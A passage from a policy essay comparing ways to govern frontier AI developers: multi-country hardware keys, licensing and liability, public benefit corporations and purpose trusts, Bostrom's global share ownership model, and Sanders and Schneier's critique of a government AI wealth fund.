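The members could also build their leverage into the hardware. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests this for a private company, but it would suit a public project too. Several countries would each hold a secret digital key and use it to send regular messages to the data centres, which would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of six messages, any four countries could stop the project by withholding their messages, but no country could do so alone.

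Such a system would turn a promise into something closer to a physical limit, but it isn't ready. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that controls built into chips could take several years to develop and deploy. The country hosting the data centres might also get around the lock, or move the weights to other computers. The other members would have to insist on the keys at the start, while the project still needed their money and chips.

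Forethought's remedy is for the project to do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. More people outside the government would then have strong models and the skill to notice abuse. But this would also bring back customers, competition between sellers and the risk of leaks, which a public monopoly was supposed to remove.

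### Licences and liability

Governments could instead weaken commercial incentives while leaving developers private. Belfield describes how a licensing system could grow in stages. Companies would first have to report large training runs in advance, and later to assess the risks and get approval before starting. They would also have to meet security standards and let auditors check how they used their data centres. Finally, a regulator could stop them from deploying a model that failed independent tests. A company that refused to cooperate could lose access to advanced chips.

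A licence takes the earlier decision about whether to test for another month away from the company, while liability leaves the company to decide but makes it pay for more of the harm. Licensing suits catastrophic risks better, because no company can pay for damage greater than its assets. If the rules cover every domestic developer, they also remove much of the advantage of skipping a test.

Both approaches leave in place the profit motive, foreign rivals, and the companies' interest in lobbying for weaker rules. A future government could also repeal them. Belfield built his plan on the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 order, which lasted less than fifteen months. The plan relies on frontier training staying extremely expensive, and Belfield acknowledges that big improvements in training methods would weaken the case for the plan.

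### Changing what a company is for

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are already public benefit corporations. Bostrom notes that this legal form gives directors more room to sacrifice profit for a public purpose, though directors of ordinary American companies already have considerable room to do so. The form evidently doesn't remove commercial pressure, because the company still needs investors and customers. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, which leaves out the people an accident would harm.

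A purpose trust goes further by changing the owner. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* recommends trusts that put a social purpose above profit, and describes them as more pluralistic than state ownership because different trusts could have different priorities. The clothing company Patagonia has a similar ownership structure. In 2022 its founder's family gave all the voting shares to a trust that protects the company's purpose, and all the non-voting shares to a non-profit that spends the dividends on protecting the environment.

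A trust that owned an AI developer would have no investors to satisfy. But unlike Patagonia, an AI developer has to raise tens of billions of dollars to keep up with its competitors, and that need led OpenAI to accept investors when it was still a non-profit. Several trusts with different priorities would also still be rivals, and each might think its purpose too important to let the others win.

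### Letting the world buy shares

Bostrom would keep the profit motive and try to reduce hostility between countries. In his model, one or more AI companies list their shares, and people and governments around the world buy them, including the governments of US rivals. A single foreign country might own up to 20%. The host government regulates safety and can forbid a launch, but it promises not to nationalise the company. Some data centres might be abroad, to make the company harder to seize.

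A country that owns part of the leading developer would lose less if that developer won, so its enmity, in the racing model's terms, would fall. Bostrom expects only a modest effect, and accepts that China would probably continue its own projects. He also argues that share ownership is fairer than nationalisation, since an American state project would exclude the 96% of people who live elsewhere. That comparison somewhat overstates the fairness of share ownership, because most people have little or no money to invest.

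The model requires little new law, and Anthropic's stock market listing has already brought the industry closer to it. But Bostrom assumes that profit would still strongly influence the company's decisions. If there were several such companies, one might hold back a harmful product only for another to sell it. If there were only one, domestic racing would end, but the company would have a monopoly. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

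He sees an advantage in politicians and other powerful people owning shares, because they would then oppose any attempt to seize the company. Their shares would also give them a reason to oppose a long and expensive pause.

### When the government owns half

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would give the whole government that kind of interest. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) share the senator's aims but object to his method in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. They argue that a government that owned half of the AI companies would profit from their growth, so it would be tempted to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI where it isn't suitable. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of a public holding in it would double too, so the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell chips as much as any private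 investor would.

Anthropic was briefly worth $2 trillion in November 2026, so a half share would have been worth $1 trillion. At that valuation, a safety rule that lowered the company's value by 10% would cost the public fund $100 billion, and voters who received payments from the fund might notice. The government already has some financial interest in the company's value because it taxes profits, but a half share would make that interest much stronger.

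Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back the government's action on climate change, and to American public pension funds, which have to put returns first. These examples show that public owners often behave like other investors. They are less informative about the kind of fund the senator wants, which would have explicit power to block dangerous decisions.

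An arrangement like Patagonia's could reduce the conflict. The public fund would hold non-voting shares that pay dividends, and an independent trust would hold the votes but receive no money. The people deciding whether to block a launch would not profit from it. But the government would still receive the dividends and write the safety laws.

Sanders and Schneier would rather separate the money from the control altogether. They would raise money through taxes, such as one on the energy data centres use, and have public institutions build models that compete with the companies' products. But an energy tax brings in more as the industry grows, so the government would still have some interest in growth. Public models would give people an alternative and might push companies to behave better. But the best example they offer, Switzerland's Apertus, is well behind the frontier, so it puts little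 pressure on the companies whose models are most dangerous.
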